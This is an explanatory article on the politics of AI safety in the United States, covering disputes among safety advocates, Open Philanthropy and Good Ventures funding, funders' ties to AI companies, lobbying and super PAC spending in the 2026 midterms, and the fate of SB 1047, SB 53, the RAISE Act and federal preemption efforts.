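AI safety advocates criticise one another's bills, sometimes for the reasons Metzger gives. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would have required separate permits for the hardware, training, storage and release of high-risk models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks superintelligence built under present conditions would probably kill everyone, reviewed the draft line by line in *RTFB*. He objected that officials would score applicants partly on reputation, which could lock out newcomers, and that the computing threshold for oversight was too low. He also doubted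 that models with freely downloadable weights could meet the criteria. One criterion was a plan to shut the system down if necessary, which a developer cannot do once strangers have copies. Green-Lowe offered an exemption from the application fee as reassurance, but it would not have solved that problem.

Most of these disputes are about means. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who posts online as lukeprog, has written that, by his own reasoning, everyone will probably die or be disempowered if anyone builds superintelligence under current conditions, though he is less sure once he takes other people's opinions into account. He and Mowshowitz would give a legislator different advice on a bill, but neither would call the danger imaginary.

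People in the field also disagree about how to spend the money. One advocate complained that the field's grantmaking teams had four academic thinkers for every person with a background in political advocacy, and that good proposals therefore had no one to draft them as bills or press for their passage. If that is right, the donors built an organisation poorly equipped for lobbying in the legal sense.

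Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. His team recommended such groups to other donors instead. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for conservative work on AI risk and that promising projects were scarcer than money. His critics replied that conservatives had little reason to start projects when the largest donor might refuse to fund them.

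Coefficient Giving confirmed in its 2025 post that some conservative groups might not fit Good Ventures, and advised that right-of-centre groups do better with recognisably right-of-centre funders. A suspicious reader could see this as advice on how to disguise a single agenda. Following it could also make grantees more independent, since a group with several donors can risk offending one of them. Which is right depends on how the new donors choose grantees. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 of these donors, and if they all follow its recommendations, the number of donors will grow faster than the range of opinion behind the grants.

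Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, made the harshest complaint about Good Ventures. He argued on a podcast that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024. As a result, he said, Open Philanthropy's staff could fund only projects that were obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because they had too little contact with him to argue for exceptions. Habryka was not neutral, since Open Philanthropy had cut funding for much of Lightcone's work. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written one.

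Some of the facts are undisputed. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants. Among other subjects, it would not fund research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Moskovitz objected that "PR risk" was too narrow a description. He said he felt responsible for every grantee, though he could not know them all. Defending them, he said, used up energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than money. When Habryka told him that people were now afraid to speak or act freely, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect but said he had not intended it.

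The quarrel weakens the idea of a donor spreading his own fears about AI in Washington, because the more alarmed party was complaining that the donor was too cautious. It also supports Metzger's point about concentration, since a change of mood in one household could end whole lines of research. Open Philanthropy itself called such reliance on one funder a structural risk, and the reliance has continued. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff wrote that they expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI in 2026. The Washington researcher who would criticise the funders only anonymously therefore had some reason to be careful.

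### Ties to AI companies

Several people at the funders have left company boards over conflicts of interest. Holden Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped launch Anthropic. Muehlhauser later left Anthropic's board because of a conflict with his policy work at Open Philanthropy.

Karnofsky could not resolve his other conflict, Amodei's shares, that way. When asked about it, he acknowledged that it was significant and would not go away. She did not plan to sell all the shares, partly because they carried important voting rights. He added that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it had any effect. That is plainly true of a pause, but less clear for rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than its rivals.

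Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where he led the writing of its February 2026 safety policy. According to Transformer, he has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. The policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic, but Karnofsky has noted that the company's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews.

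Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, although the promises are not legally binding. Chen (2026) noted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI investments. TNW pointed out that a fall in AI shares would therefore shrink the budget for checking AI companies just when the checks were most needed.

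Moskovitz had already promised to give away any return from Anthropic. According to *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-compiled profile on Longterm Wiki, he and Tuna moved $500 million of their stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving lacked the personal stakes others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some of the people most worried about AI do not accept such assurances. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her organisation for that reason. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies. These critics think the funders will never restrict the industry enough, while Metzger thinks they want to restrict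 it too much. Both complaints could be justified if the funders favoured rules that burdened small developers and left Anthropic free to continue. Elmore's failure to get a grant is poor evidence of that, since a funder may think a campaign for a pause will not work.

Grantees differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their staff. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047, had no published policy on donations from employees of large AI companies.

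## Lobbying money and legislative results on each side

Metzger and the people he criticises disagree about whether the groups funded by effective altruist donors act together, whether they outspend their opponents, and whether they get the laws they want.

### Whether the groups act together

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group, asked Congress for almost exactly what Metzger fears. In 2024 it drafted the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill that would have required permits from a new federal agency. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, attacked the bill in Reason.

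Chilson described a registry of high-performance AI chips, with criminal penalties for anyone who bought, sold or gave away even one without the right form. Open-source projects would have had to verify who their users were and whether each had a legitimate purpose. If the president declared an AI emergency, the agency's administrator could have seized hardware and posted guards at computing sites. Chilson also wrote that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe replied that the limit was two months, which is still a long time for one official to be able to close an industry.

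According to Chilson, AI "doomers" were backed by hundreds of millions of effective altruist dollars. Little of that money reached the center. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, supported it, but Open Philanthropy and the other large grantmakers did not. The center held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. In 2025 it ran out of money and closed. A former staffer partly blamed the center, which had hired too quickly and lost two of its founding team. The staffer also thought funders held advocacy to too high a standard because they feared it could make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in bad rules.

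If the large donors had been campaigning for licensing, this would have been the obvious group to fund. Its closure shows that Open Philanthropy did not fund advocacy for the most restrictive federal bill that its critics cite. It does not prove that the donors had no common plan, because they may have thought the group was ineffective.

The evidence of shared funding is better. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation, to a project set up by the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from Open Philanthropy. Humans First began as an alliance of left and right, but relaunched in April 2026 as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine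 and approve the most powerful models before release. This proposal is close to the licensing that Open Philanthropy's grantees had recommended in 2023.

Some of Trump's allies called Humans First an "astroturf" group, meaning a rich donor's campaign presented as a popular one. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First had separated from it before she joined, and that the group had taken no money from him. Her reply does not contradict the newspaper's account of the group's origins, but those origins do not show who directs it now, and Bannon's distrust of Silicon Valley did not depend on a grant from Moskovitz.

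Americans for Responsible Innovation now fits Metzger's account better than it did in 2023, when its co-founder said he was paying for everything himself. Good Ventures later made a significant contribution to the group on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The group's president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, also leads one of the election committees in the pro-regulation network Public First.

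Some supporters of AI safety spending also think the field is too narrow. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Leicht described a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington that mostly used the same tactics and had every incentive to protect their position. When Anthropic looked for a group to fund, he wrote, it found only a few with credible political staff. Leicht wanted new donors to fund competing organisations, partly because opponents can easily attack closely linked groups associated with effective altruism.

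The groups disagree about what they want. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, covered a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. These aims require different laws, and the second is much more convenient for Anthropic.

The industry's network is at least as tightly organised. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found that people from one Republican consulting firm, Targeted Victory, held senior positions across Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry election network, and its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI. Leading the Future's two directors had justified their work by warning of "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down, much as Metzger had justified his.

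### What each side spends

The largest totals in this debate are the least useful because they don't separate out spending on AI. The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, told the Examiner that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years on political causes, grantmaking, lobbying and undisclosed political funding. Not all of that can have gone to AI. Six years of philanthropic giving to AI safety at the 2024 level, as estimated by Coefficient Giving, would total $2.7 billion to $4.5 billion, and giving was much lower in the earlier years. Writing in Compact, William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute gave a figure of $1.25 billion for six grantmakers in 2025, but he did not say how much of it went to AI.

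Most AI safety grants pay for research. The former Center for AI Policy employee estimated that about $20 million a year went to direct advocacy, assuming the field spent $800 million in total. This was a rough guess, with a stated range of 1% to 15% of the total, or $8 million to $120 million.

Companies report their lobbying to Congress, so their figures are more reliable. Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*, citing the campaign group Issue One, reported that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on direct lobbying. Only part of that sum concerned AI rules, because these companies also lobby on subjects such as privacy and competition law. Even so, they probably outspent the safety groups on lobbying as the law defines it.

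| Kind of money | Period | Safety side | Industry side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for all AI safety work | 2024 | $450–750 million | No comparable figure |
| Grants for direct advocacy | 2025 | About $20 million (rough estimate) | No comparable figure |
| Registered lobbying, all subjects | 2025 | No comparable figure | $50.9 million (four companies) |
| Super PAC election spending | To late June 2026 | Nearly $28 million | $22 million |
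| New York's 12th District primary | To June 2026 | About $15 million | More than $8.1 million |

Companies have paid for congressional fellows too. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six AI fellows in Congress with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The conflict-of-interest objection to Horizon's fellowships applies at least as strongly here, because the companies had products that Congress might regulate.

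Election spending came later and from different donors. The super PAC network Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national standard. Public First was formed a few months later to oppose it and campaigns for stronger safeguards. Each network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans.

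Anthropic is the main backer of Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the company barred the network's nonprofit arm from spending its gift on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million. Metzger originally complained about philanthropists who had no AI product to sell. An AI company paying for a campaign to regulate AI is closer to the "bootlegger" in the old story, although Anthropic may believe in the rules as well as benefit from them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted both camps as one industry and found that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors.

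The June figures in the table come from Fortune (2026), which used a count by Transformer. Overall, the safety side had spent about $6 million more than the industry side. Its lead in the New York race was larger than that, so the industry side had spent slightly more across all the other races.

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported after the November midterms that AI super PACs from both camps had spent a combined $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker Citation Needed had recorded $24.7 million in spending by Leading the Future's committees by July, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported about $10 million more for the general election. Together, these come to roughly $35 million, excluding any late primaries. On the other side, *AI safety money floods into political races*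 (Curi, 2026) reported $48 million by mid-October, but this figure is broader because it includes donations by individuals, including researchers, as well as spending by safety groups.

These numbers contradict both AFTF's portrayal of the industry as defenceless and the idea that safety groups are always the poorer side. The industry had more in reserve. According to NOTUS, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone. The network still had just over $20 million after the election. Brockman had cancelled a second planned gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

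### What the election money bought

The most expensive contest was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future paid for attacks on him in the Democratic primary for the 12th District, while Public First supported him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed a prominent opponent without gaining an ally.

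The industry's candidate also lost in the competitive general election where it spent the most. A committee from Leading the Future and a separate group that favours data centres spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, the Democratic candidate, who called her "Data Center Darline".

Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency committees, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, spent small sums on races their favoured candidates were already likely to win and then advertised a high success rate. Leading the Future's record in safe seats is therefore a poor measure of its power.

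The advertisements are also a poor guide to opinion on AI. By August 2026 researchers had catalogued more than 175 of them, and the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that most did not discuss AI as an issue. Hiscott and Hendrycks welcomed the results for candidates who favoured regulation but thought it was unclear how much AI had affected the congressional races. In a poll they cited, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but larger shares named corruption and the cost of living.

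### The defeat of SB 1047

SB 1047 is the best test of whether the funded groups could use their access to get a law passed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Its outside sponsors were Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The version the legislature passed covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut down the models they controlled, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

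AFTF campaigned against an earlier version of the bill. Transformer, a site whose main funder by 2026 was Coefficient Giving, disputed AFTF's claims that the bill's proposed Frontier Model Division would have police powers and could jail developers. It also reported that Wiener rejected Brian Chau's claim that legislators had "fast tracked" the bill.

The bill's text mostly supports Transformer. The division would have received safety certifications and issued guidance, with no power to search premises or arrest anyone. The state attorney general would have enforced the law through civil lawsuits. The talk of jail had a small basis, because developers would have had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury and could have been prosecuted for a deliberate lie. Legislators removed both the perjury clause and the division in August 2024.

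Chilson made a related mistake in Reason when he wrote that the division could block research proposals it disliked. SB 1047 had no approval step. His complaint about vague wording was fairer, since developers would have had to learn from guidance and court cases what "reasonable care" required. AFTF also could have made a better argument about open models. A developer that released a model would have kept some responsibility for what others made from it, unless those others spent more than $10 million retraining it.

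Alliance for the Future (AFTF) was a small part of the opposition to the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also fought it. AFTF pointed to opposition from the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, Democrats on the House Science Committee and the California Republican Jay Obernolte. After the August amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also said that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and would apply strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. AFTF could agree with the last point. But Newsom accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting,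 whereas AFTF advised waiting for experience of real harm.

### Later state laws and federal preemption

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the earlier bill's audits and shutdown requirement. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that focuses on state legislatures, co-sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it. The Secure AI Project also worked with Bores on New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. New York enacted those changes in early 2026.

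Safety advocates won laws in two large states after giving up some of the provisions Metzger would most dislike. Neither law requires a licence. Their thresholds also exempt small developers, so the claim that safety rules crush start-ups applies less to these laws than to the 2023 licensing proposals.

AFTF has focused on overriding such laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and AFTF urged the Senate to keep the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Grants to safety groups can't explain a margin that large. Leicht described an opposition that included child safety groups, labour unions and right-wing populists, most of whom would never have traded away state laws for a narrow bill on catastrophic risk.

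In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress. Alliance for the Future joined the Americans for Prosperity letter supporting a temporary and partial override, arguing that states were writing conflicting rules for systems that operate across their borders.

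Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte offered a compromise in mid-2026, the draft Great American AI Act. It would have put a version of the strongest state safety rules into federal law and given more money to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thought the draft offered real gains in safety but would probably have failed anyway.

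Their refusal is some of the best evidence that the main safety groups act together. It also shows that they would rather keep existing state laws than accept a national safety law on industry's terms. In October 2026, Leading the Future was still reminding them that any federal AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate.
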